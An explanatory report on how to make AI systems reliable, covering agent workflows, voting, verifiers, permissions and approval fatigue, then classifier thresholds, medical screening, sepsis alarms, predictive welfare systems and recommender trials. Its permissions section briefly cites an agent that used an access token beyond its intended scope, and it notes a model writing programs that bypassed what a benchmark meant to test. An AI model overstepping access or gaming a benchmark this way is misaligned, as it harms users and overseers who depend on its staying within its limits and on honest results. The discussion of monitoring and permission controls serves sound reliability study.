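Cohen (2026), in *Our AI agent experience*, argues against spending limits because a company can recover from overspending in the next quarter but not from being left behind. Whether that holds depends on what the money buys. Shortly before the cap, a senior Uber executive said the productivity gains were not clear enough to justify the cost, which fits the finding by Demirer and colleagues that a large increase in code led to few additional releases. Landymore adds that AI companies may be selling tokens below cost to attract customers, in which case a budget that works at today's prices could fail later.

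## Does limiting what an agent may do make it more reliable?

Limits usually make an agent more reliable when people can write down the steps in advance or easily check each result. They help less on open-ended work, and in programming the newest agents that choose their own steps have overtaken the fixed workflows that beat agents in 2024. Developers mainly limit agents by fixing the order of the steps, having several copies of a model vote on each step, using a verifier to choose among attempts, or restricting what the agent may do without permission. Asking a person to approve every action protects much less than it seems to, because people soon stop checking the requests.

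### How companies keep agents in check

Companies that put agents into daily use in 2025 mostly allowed them little freedom. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 306 people who build agents and interviews with 20 teams. Of the surveyed systems, 86 were in production or pilot use. Among the 60 whose builders answered a question about autonomy, 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams set the sequence of steps in advance. Only one let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox isolated from live systems.

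One team's system prepares insurance approval requests for clinicians. It looks up the patient's cover, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each stage but cannot skip or reorder the stages. Another team's agent investigates faults in live software and writes a bug report for an engineer, but it cannot change the software.

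The ten-step limit is consistent with how errors compound, because short runs have few steps in which mistakes can build up. If a person corrects the work at each stop, earlier mistakes don't carry over into the next run.

The survey doesn't show that limited agents fail less often than unrestricted ones. Pan and colleagues studied only systems that had reached pilots or users, and they recruited many participants through their own contacts and at events for people who build agents. Their data also date from 2025, before models could finish work that takes a person a week. The interviews are better evidence of why teams limited their agents, which they did deliberately because reliability was their main difficulty.

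Most of these "agents" are closer to fixed workflows, because prewritten code, rather than the model's output, determines what runs next. Anthropic distinguished workflows from agents in this way in December 2024 and recommended workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictable results. Many real systems, including the insurance system, combine the two.

### Fixed workflows

A fixed workflow sets the steps in advance, so the model cannot stray from them. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Agentless* on 300 bug reports from SWE-bench. Their program put every bug through the same three stages. The model first narrowed the search from files to functions to lines, then wrote several candidate fixes. In the last stage, it wrote tests to reproduce the bug, and the program used these and the project's existing tests to rank the fixes and submit the top-ranked one.

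This workflow solved 32% of the problems, more than any open-source agent at the time, at $0.70 per problem. Xia and colleagues argued that agents could take 30 or 40 turns on a problem and were bad at discarding misleading information, so one wrong step could distort everything after it.

That lead has gone. In September 2025, *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported the best score for a fixed workflow so far, 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems. The workflow reached that score by generating 40 candidate fixes and 40 tests per problem; with one of each, it solved 48.0%. A version of the same model trained to work as a free agent solved 48.6% in a single attempt, so the two designs were about equal when each had one try.

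In 2026, free agents running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved between 75.6% and 76.8% of the same set in one attempt, according to Rahman and colleagues. Better models account for part of the gap of about 15 points, so a fixed workflow running one of them might also score much higher. But Yang and colleagues note that workflows struggle when a programming problem needs several rounds of changes. When a test fails, an agent can go back and look in a different file, but a workflow that has passed its search stage cannot. The main strength of software agents is that such feedback lets them recover from most of their first mistakes, and a one-way workflow gives this up.

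Outside programming, there is still good evidence for fixed workflows. Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, built a workflow by hand for each of 19 tasks and compared it with a free agent that had the same tools. They also tested the model's first answer without tools. All three approaches used DeepSeek-V3.1.

| Task | Fixed workflow | Free agent | Single answer |
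|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about financial reports | 75% | 32% | 62% |
| Applying tax rules | 50% | 15% | 11% |
| Working with medical records | 87% | 69% | 0% |
| Retail customer service | 52% | 56% | 11% |
| Working out dates from a description | 84% | 93% | 52% |
| Average of all 19 tasks | 64% | 56% | 47% |
| Average cost per 100 attempts | $0.70 | $1.66 | $0.44 |

The workflow was more accurate on 12 of the 19 tasks and cost less than half as much on average. The free agent often wrote tool requests that failed because of errors in format or content. The free agent did slightly better in customer service, where nobody can predict what the customer will say next. On two of the puzzles, the single answer beat both.

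The comparison is somewhat biased towards the workflows, because people tuned each one on practice data while the free agent had only a default prompt. Part of the difference therefore comes from human knowledge of the task. Agents with stronger models would also make fewer errors in tool requests. The result is still useful to an employer, who has to choose between paying someone to write down the procedure and paying for a model to work it out each time.

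### Voting on very small steps

Voting tries to catch errors at each step before they can spread. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, so that it finishes 37% of 100-step tasks. Now three copies of the model answer each step, and the software keeps the answer that at least two of them give. The vote goes wrong only if at least two copies are wrong:

chance of a wrong vote = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

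Success over 100 steps is then 0.9997¹⁰⁰, or 97%, for three times as many calls to the model.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), at the research lab of the IT services company Cognizant, used a stronger form of this method in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models that had to write out the whole solution almost always failed with more than five or six disks.

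The researchers called a model separately for every move, giving it the rules, a strategy to follow, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which the software passed to the next call. No call included the full history, so a long record could not confuse the model. For each move, the software collected answers until one led every other by three votes. It discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers often came from muddled reasoning. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model even in 2025, completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

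The method scales well on paper. Let p be the chance that one answer is right, k the required lead and s the number of steps. If every wrong answer is the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for a vote, then:

success = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

At an error rate of one in 1,000, which is roughly the model's, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes gives a 99.9% chance of finishing all million steps. Requiring a lead of two gives a 35% chance, and taking a single answer per step gives practically none. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer would need only a few more votes per step.

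Few ordinary tasks meet the conditions that made this possible. The prompt supplied the strategy, every step had the same form, and the software could check whether two answers matched exactly. A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues chose it to test whether models can carry out a plan, and left open how to test whether models can devise one. They say it is unclear which important problems people can break into such small steps.

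The steps must be small because long answers rarely match. If each call made 50 moves instead of one, two calls would have to agree on all 50 for their votes to count together, and the cost would rise exponentially with the number of moves per call. Dividing work between several agents has a similar limit. *When to Use Subagents* (September 2026) finds that it offers little over a single agent when the parts of a task depend closely on one another, and that adding more agents does not reliably help.

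### When the copies make the same mistake

The 97% figure assumes that the three copies err independently. Suppose half of the 1% error rate comes from mistakes that all three copies share, such as the same misreading of an instruction. The vote removes nearly all the independent errors and none of the shared ones, so about 0.5% of steps still go wrong. The success rate over 100 steps is then 60%. If all the errors are shared, the success rate stays at 37%, and the employer has paid for two extra copies without gaining any reliability.

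Even in the puzzle, some errors were correlated across answers. One move needed 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason. When the software repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, the first two answers were both wrong on many more moves than would be expected if errors were independent.

Models often make the same errors on other tasks too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Weaker models in the vote may explain part of the shortfall, but voting can also lower the score when every vote comes from the same model. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a majority of three Gemini runs scored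 77.4 on questions about videos, against 78.5 for a single call, because the runs repeated the same misreadings.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. Agreement between runs is therefore a less trustworthy sign of correctness when models use reasoning.

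Voting can also reduce accuracy. If a model's most likely answer to a question is wrong, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that this happened to small models on most of the hard science problems it tested.

### Choosing among attempts with a verifier

A verifier can pick the right answer even when most attempts are wrong. For 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so a perfect verifier would have scored 98.4%, compared with 84.3% for the vote. The difficulty is finding a verifier that can recognise the right answer.

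Tests are the best way to check code. In the Kimi-Dev experiments, choosing among candidate fixes by running tests consistently beat choosing the most common fix, even though the model had written the tests itself. Choosing with the benchmark's hidden tests would have done better still, so the model's tests missed some faults.

Many tasks have no such tests, and general-purpose models are poor substitutes because even the best miss the first mistake in most long runs. Rahman and colleagues therefore trained a small model, Scout, specifically to detect mistakes. Scout has four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the frontier models it was compared with. They trained it on 1,904 runs in which people had marked every step as right or wrong.

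Scout's training had two stages. It first imitated written explanations of why each step was right or wrong. It then wrote its own analyses and was rewarded when they matched the human labels. Because most steps are correct, the reward had to discourage Scout from approving everything. Averaging its accuracy on right steps and on wrong steps would still give half the maximum reward for doing so. Multiplying the two accuracies instead gives zero for approving everything or rejecting everything.

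To test whether this helps agents, Rahman and colleagues took several recorded attempts at each task and had Scout choose one.

| How the attempt was chosen | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash chooses | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Scout chooses | 90.2% | 78.0% |

On Terminal-Bench, Scout cut the failure rate almost in half, from 18.2% to 9.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, it cut failures by only about a tenth. Most of Scout's training runs came from terminal tasks, which probably explains part of the difference. The Terminal-Bench result is also based on only 89 tasks, so the gain is seven or eight tasks. On a set of biological data analyses not used in Scout's training, success rose from 50.1% to 53.2%.

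A verifier cannot help when every attempt at a task fails. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, so even a perfect verifier could not have raised its success rate on them above about 67%. The employer also pays for every attempt, about five per task in the Terminal-Bench test.

Choosing among attempts also works only when the rejected ones have no lasting effects, which rules out irreversible actions such as payments and emails. For those, a verifier would have to stop the agent before it takes a wrong step. Rahman and colleagues suggest using Scout this way, but their experiment tested only the choice between finished runs.

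### Permissions and approvals

Permission limits reduce the damage an agent's mistakes can do, but they don't make the agent smarter or improve its plans. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave some agents read-only access, ran others in sandboxes, and checked their changes against rules before applying them to live systems. One team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it. The access token that the PocketOS agent found would have been harmless if it had covered only the web addresses it was meant for.

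Such limits hold whatever the model decides, unlike an instruction in the prompt, but they take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but demanding, since someone has to configure each new capability. If the limits are too tight, the agent cannot do its job, and users are tempted to remove them. Claude Code lets them do so with a setting called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`.

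Human approval is a compromise in which the agent can propose anything but a person decides. Claude Code used to ask users by default before running commands or changing files, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that they approved 97% of the prompts. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced this default for most individual and team plans with "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each command and blocks those it classes as dangerous.

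That figure alone proves little, since most commands are safe and a careful person would approve them too. A test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to the blog Hyrax, which summarises Anthropic's data, testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier caught 89%, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on.

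Anthropic ran the test itself and has a commercial interest in the result, because agents that stop less often get more use. Testers may also have been less careful than people protecting their own data. But the fall from 17% to 5% is hard to explain by carelessness alone, since it happened within sessions. The fall fits what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after clicking "approve" many times.

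A reviewer who catches so few problems adds little reliability. If reviewers caught and fixed 13.6% of all errors, the same share as in the test, an agent with a 1% error rate per step would finish 42% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. The classifier does much better but still lets through about one dangerous command in nine, so a company also needs backups and narrow permissions.

People do better with fewer and larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work. A plan is short, arrives once and describes choices the user cares about. The rejections show that users read the plans, but 39% doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch, because a user may reject a plan after a change of mind.

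This casts doubt on the value of frequent human checks in general. Pan and colleagues counted how many steps an agent takes before a person intervenes, but not how often that person finds a problem. Someone who checks every five steps may protect a company less than someone who reads the plan at the start and then approves only the payments.

### What the limits cost

The most obvious drawback of limiting an agent is that it can do fewer kinds of work. A fixed workflow for insurance approvals cannot answer a question about a late refund. Removing the loop also hurts performance considerably, even on narrow work. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) compared small open models that could only answer in a chat with the same models working in a loop on real files. The loop raised the pass rate by 24 to 65 percentage points, except for the smallest models, which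 could not use the tools reliably. For many tasks, it is therefore better to limit the loop's length and the agent's choices and powers than to remove the loop.

Building the limits also takes work. Kumar and colleagues spent about six weeks on their 19 workflows and tools, with each researcher taking one to three tasks. Part of this work may soon be automated. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote and revised both the workflows and the tools for eight of the tasks, and average accuracy reached 76%, compared with 55% for the human-written versions. The 76% is probably too high, because it comes from the best of five rounds, measured on the same data used to select that round. For some tasks the model wrote ordinary programs that never called a language model. These cost almost nothing to run but avoided the reasoning the benchmark was supposed to test.

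Extra structure can also make an agent worse. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025) compared several ways of dividing the work of writing a program. The lowest-scoring version began with an agent that designed the program. A version without the designer, in which one agent wrote the code from the original requirements and another tested it, did better. The researchers suspect that the design misled the later agents, much as a wrong early decision does within a single run. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) found that teams of agents wrote programs that were more complete, but that single agents' programs were more likely to run. It judged single agents better overall.

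Despite these results, more software around the model can sometimes help. Chen and colleagues reported that a better harness can lengthen the tasks that the same model completes. The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on the kind of structure added. A test run after every change gives the agent new information about the world, while a plan written in advance by another model only adds that model's guesses.

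Limits also become outdated as models change. Prompts and workflows come to depend on how a particular model behaves, and Pan and colleagues found that an upgrade could break them, so some teams kept an old model running beside the new one. A limit that compensated for a weakness in 2024, such as a fixed procedure for finding the faulty file, may only slow down a model that no longer has the weakness. Permission limits hold up better because they still prevent an agent from, say, deleting backups, however capable it becomes.

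## What do classifiers and recommender systems deliver, and what harm do they do?

Classifiers and recommender systems deliver gains that large trials can measure, such as finding more cancers with less work for radiologists. They have also done serious harm, mostly where an institution acted on wrong output or where the system learned to increase something, such as viewing time, that differs from what users need. Both are easier to test than an agent because they make one decision at a time. An operator can count errors on past cases, set the confidence score required before anyone acts, send doubtful cases to a person, and compare the system with the old way of working in a live trial.

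### Setting the threshold

A bank can test a fraud classifier on last year's card payments, since it already knows which were fraudulent, and count two kinds of error. A false alarm blocks an honest payment, and a miss lets a fraud through. Raising the threshold, the score above which the bank blocks a payment, reduces false alarms but increases misses.

The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, cFP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and cFN the cost of a miss (a false negative). Blocking the payment costs (1 − p) × cFP on average, and letting it through costs p × cFN. Blocking is cheaper when p × cFN is larger than (1 − p) × cFP, which rearranges to:

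flag when p > cFP / (cFP + cFN)

If a false alarm costs $20 and a missed fraud costs $480, the threshold for blocking a payment is a 20/500, or 4%, chance of fraud. The bank should then block payments that are up to 96% likely to be legitimate.

The bank can also ask a person to check a payment. Suppose a check costs $4 and always gives the right answer. The bank should let a payment through without a check when p × $480 is below $4, which means a fraud risk under about 0.8%. It should block a payment without a check when (1 − p) × $20 is below $4, which means a risk above 80%. It should send everything in between to the person. At a risk of 4%, allowing or blocking the payment without a check costs $19.20 on average, so the check saves $15.20. A careless checker saves much less, and Claude Code's testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were shown.

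The rule works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, so that about four in every 100 payments scored at 4% turn out to be fraudulent. It also depends on whose losses the bank counts. A customer stranded at a petrol station by a blocked payment loses more than the bank does, so a bank that counts only its own $20 loss will block too many honest payments.

### Why most alarms can be false

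Suppose a disease affects 0.5% of the population, and a test detects 90% of the people who have it while wrongly flagging 2% of those who don't. Of 100,000 people, 500 are ill and the test flags 450 of them. It also flags 1,990 of the 99,500 healthy people. Only 450 of the 2,440 people flagged, about 18%, are ill.

Most people expect a figure closer to 90% because they overlook how many healthy people the test could flag by mistake. Improving detection hardly helps, since even if the test found every ill person, only 20% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.2% would raise that share to 69%. The original test would reach 70% in a clinic where 5% of the patients were ill, so a trial there would badly overstate how well the test works on everyone else.

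A low share of correct flags can still be acceptable. There are 4.4 false alarms here for every case found, so flagging is worthwhile on average if a miss does more than 4.4 times as much harm as a false alarm. This condition is easy to meet when a flag leads to a second scan, and much harder to meet when it leads to an accusation.

### Breast screening

Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every X-ray independently, although most images show no cancer. The radiologists still miss many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports detection rates of about 70% to 72% for the German programme between 2011 and 2016, with double reading.

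The best evidence that a classifier can improve on this comes from a Swedish trial, reported by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The software scored each examination for risk and helped radiologists spot cancers. One radiologist read each low- or intermediate-risk examination and two read each high-risk one, so a person read every image.

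Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031). In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. About 90% of the examinations needed only one reader, and *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports a 44.3% reduction in reading work in the trial's interim results.

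The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 12% fewer with AI. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. Its designers set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and the result narrowly met that test.

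The rise in detection is therefore stronger evidence than the fall in interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. With about 53,000 women in each group, screening with AI found roughly 75 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening. Some may never have made the woman ill, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. According to the position paper, a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up is needed to show how many women benefited from the earlier diagnosis.

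Results from ordinary use are similar. In a German study of 463,094 women, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.7 without it, while the share of women called back hardly changed. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Neither study assigned women at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

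Even with AI, only 28.3% of the women called back in the Swedish interim results had cancer, compared with 24.8% without it. The programme can tolerate this because a false alarm leads to more tests and then a doctor's decision, and a missed cancer does far more harm than a second visit.

### A hospital alarm

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, kills quickly but responds to early treatment, so a classifier that warned doctors in time would be very valuable. Hundreds of hospitals adopted one sold by Epic Systems, a large American maker of hospital software. Epic claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC, which Rabanser and colleagues also applied to agents' confidence, measures here how well the classifier separates patients who develop sepsis from those who don't. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

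In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), researchers outside Epic tested the company's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. The dispute was partly over how to define sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he thought too imprecise to matter to patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later test in two county emergency departments, found the alarm too insensitive to be useful and about as good as random alerts at clearing patients without sepsis.

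These results apply to an older version of the model. Epic released a new one in 2022 and tunes it to each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems after they switched to the new version. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

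| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | False alarms among patients without sepsis | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 4% | 20% |

The last two columns show the effect of base rates. The model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it best at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of its flags were correct there than in Oregon because sepsis was much rarer. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases also varied, from 14 out of 100 in Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients or raise far too many alarms.

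The new version beat the old one at all four sites, where only 7% to 14% of the old model's flags were right. When the new version correctly predicted sepsis, it typically did so between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before doctors first showed suspicion, for example by ordering antibiotics. Those hours could save lives, but Wong and colleagues tested only how well the model predicts, not whether patients did better because of it. They also left out patients who met the definition of sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count, who made up between 10% and 30% of the cases.

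By the threshold rule, a hospital should tolerate even Michigan's rate of about seven false alarms for every correct one, because a missed case of sepsis surely does more harm than seven needless checks. But the rule assumes that every false alarm does the same harm, and staff tire of repeated alarms. At Michigan's figures, the model would wrongly flag about 44 patients a day, and it updates each patient's score every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* counted every score separately and found roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. Nurses who get used to ignoring false alerts may ignore a true one as well, so the harm from false alarms includes some of the cases that staff later miss. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, for instance for eight hours after the first.

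Hospitals have been slow to act on this evidence. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients. According to Epic, 731 hospitals used the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 health care organisations still ran the original.

### Judging people by their predicted future

Some classifiers detect what is already present, such as a cancer in an X-ray. Governments and companies also use classifiers to decide how to treat people based on what they may do or become, and these uses have done worse harm.

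The best-known case is the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal. In 2013 the Netherlands introduced an algorithm to detect fraud in welfare payments. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that it wrongly accused about 30,000 parents, some of whom ended up with debts of hundreds of thousands of euros. Many decisions relied on incorrect data, and the families had no way to contest them. The prime minister and his cabinet resigned over the scandal.

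The threshold rule shows how far such a system can be from a defensible setting. Suppose that a false accusation costs a family €100,000 and a missed fraud costs the state €10,000. The state should then act only when it is at least 91% sure of fraud (100,000/110,000). If it counts only its own losses, plus perhaps €500 for handling a complaint, the threshold falls to about 5% (500/10,500). The classifier might be equally accurate in both cases. The algorithm was only part of what went wrong, because officials also chose to demand the money back without a hearing that could have caught the errors.

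Wang, Kapoor and colleagues generalise from cases like this. They use the term predictive optimisation for systems that predict something about a person's future and use the prediction to make a decision about them, such as whether to grant bail, offer a loan or investigate a family. They found 47 such systems in 387 reports, articles and web pages, then examined eight of the most consequential for seven flaws. They conclude that people should treat any such system as illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids the flaws.

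Some of the flaws are about accuracy. The Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool, was trained on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions, but violent reoffending is more than ten times rarer in some places that use it than in that data. In those places, a group that the tool rates at a 10% risk could have a risk closer to 1%, and courts would then detain people who posed little danger.

Other flaws would remain even if every prediction were right. A high bail set because of a predicted offence may make an offence more likely. A college may know that a student will probably drop out without knowing what would help. Giving people a real way to contest a decision requires staff, which uses up much of the saving that led the agency or company to automate. This last objection is the hardest to answer, because developers sell the systems on their efficiency. Upstart, a lending company,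 advertises that it fully automates about three-quarters of its loans.

The argument is less convincing when applied to prediction in general. The eight systems were chosen for their consequences, so they can't show how common the flaws are among all 47, let alone among classifiers that sort email or flag X-rays. For some of the eight, the evidence of a flaw is only partial, often because the developer publishes so little. A fair test would also compare each system with the officials it replaced. Judges, caseworkers and loan officers predict people's futures too, they make errors that nobody counts, and their decisions can be just as hard to contest. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues reasonably ask the developer to supply that comparison, since the developer has data that the people affected lack.

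### What recommendations add

Recommender systems make billions of far less serious decisions, so companies can run trials larger than any in medicine. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) uses a trial of 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers. For 60 days in early 2025, some subscribers kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the rest received every improvement that engineers released. The improvements were routine, such as retrained models and changes in how much a play or a thumbs-up counted.

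Subscribers with the updated system watched 0.37% more hours and played 1.2% more distinct titles. For someone who watches ten hours a week, that is about two extra minutes. Across a service with 97 billion hours of viewing in half a year, the same gain would add about 360 million hours. Gains of this size are typical of a mature system, and distinguishing them from noise requires a very large trial.

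It is less clear that viewers were better off. They finished 1.3% more titles and gave 0.57% more positive ratings, but the share of plays that lasted at least 30 minutes fell slightly, as did the share that earned a thumbs-up. Aridor and colleagues suspect that better recommendations led people to watch more, and that they enjoyed the extra viewing a little less, which lowered the average. The researchers, who all worked at Netflix during the study, could not tell whether the titles people switched to suited them better or worse than their old choices.

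The value of the whole system is harder to measure, since nobody runs Netflix without it. The most quoted figures come from two Netflix executives, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, who wrote in 2015 that recommendations led to 80% of viewing and valued personalisation at more than $1 billion. These are the company's own estimates and are more than ten years old. The 80% measures how much viewing started from a recommendation, not how much recommendations caused, since many people would have found the same film by searching.

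In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how much of people's viewing is due to recommendations. They built a statistical model of the choices of two million American subscribers and used it to predict viewing under simpler recommender systems.

| Replacement for the current system | Predicted fall in viewing activity |
|---|---|
| The type of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier | 4% |
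| The same popular titles for everyone | 12% |
| Random titles | 16% |

So the system that starts 80% of viewing adds about 14% over a simple list of popular titles (a rise from 88 to 100). The estimate relies on the assumption that, once the model accounts for a person's history, what Netflix showed them was as good as random. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of a separate randomised experiment. Zielnicki and colleagues, most of them Netflix employees, decline to put a precise value on what users gain. They also list field experiments, including some at Google News, YouTube, Spotify and the furniture seller Wayfair, in which personalised recommendations raised consumption compared with generic ones.

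These studies all measure how much people consume. For a furniture shop or a film service that people pay for, higher consumption is a fair if imperfect sign that they like it. Netflix tunes its system on plays and ratings because these predict whether subscribers will keep their subscriptions. The measure is weakest where the service is free and the company earns more the longer people spend on it.

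### Feeds in court

In 2026, American courts heard a series of claims that social media companies had built products to keep children watching. A California deputy attorney general opened the states' case against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, by telling the jury that its apps were designed to "hook the users, hold them for as long as they can" (Fortune, 2026).

In March, a Los Angeles jury returned the first big verdict, finding Meta and YouTube negligent in how they designed or ran their platforms and awarding a 20-year-old woman $6 million. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and she linked her later mental health problems to years of heavy use. The features at issue were autoplay and endlessly scrolling feeds (International Business Times UK, *Meta and YouTube Found Liable in Social Media Addiction Trial*). Google replied that YouTube is a streaming platform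 and that the case misunderstood it (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). A judge let the verdict stand, and Meta appealed in July. A New Mexico jury separately ordered Meta to pay $375 million over consumer protection and child safety.

The states' trial began on 18 August and ended eight days later in a settlement of up to $17 billion, paid over ten years, which the judge approved the same day. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the terms. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must stop showing them like counts, offer them a non-personalised feed, and admit an independent auditor. More than 1,200 school districts have filed their own suits, and the next of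 those trials are due in 2027.

The sums are good evidence that the companies face a serious legal risk, but poor evidence of how much harm recommendation does. A jury decides about one person, whose life has many influences besides Instagram, and a settlement ends a case without a finding on the facts. The complaints also cover the whole product, including endless scrolling, night-time notifications, like counts and cosmetic-surgery filters, which would all remain if Meta replaced its ranking algorithm with a chronological feed. The non-personalised feed is one of many remedies, which suggests that the states did not regard ranking as the only problem.

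Meta could answer the question directly with a trial like Netflix's, giving a random sample of teenagers the non-personalised feed for some months and comparing their sleep, mood and hours of use with other teenagers'. The option in the settlement won't provide that comparison, because the teenagers who choose it will differ from those who don't.

### How one error becomes many

A mistake in a sepsis model can endanger patients at every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor's mistaken idea endangers her own patients. Each hospital sees only its own share of the consequences. Epic's original sepsis model was in use at hundreds of hospitals when outside researchers published its weak results. Hospitals that use the same software also lack the protection of having two radiologists read one X-ray, who may catch each other's mistakes because they err differently.

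Conditions can also change at the same time at every site that uses a model. The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first Covid patient, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* offers two possible explanations. The model may have been less accurate for patients with Covid, which was not in its training data, or it may have correctly flagged very sick patients but produced more alerts than the staff could handle.

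Some errors reinforce themselves. A recommender learns from what people watch, and popular titles produce the most data, so it tends to recommend them when it is unsure of someone's taste. Showing them more often then produces more data about them. Engineers can weaken this loop. In the Netflix trial, the improved system shifted recommendations from the most popular 5% of titles towards moderately popular ones, although none of the changes was designed to do this, and a standard measure of how concentrated recommendations are fell by 5.7%. The least popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing, because too few people watch those titles for the system to learn much about them.

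The sepsis alarm creates a less obvious feedback loop because it can affect the records used to test it. Researchers commonly define a sepsis case partly by whether a doctor ordered antibiotics and a culture, a lab test for infection. An alarm can prompt a doctor to order both, so some patients may count as sepsis cases because the alarm went off, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. This weakens the main advantage of a single-decision model, which is that researchers can check it against past cases.

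A poorly chosen target is even harder to detect, because the model can predict it accurately. Optum, a health care company, sold a tool called ImpactPro to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but trained it to predict their health care costs. Poor access to care keeps costs low for some very sick people, so the tool ranked them below healthier patients who had seen more doctors. Tests of its cost predictions would not have exposed the error, which appeared only when researchers compared its scores with how ill the patients were.

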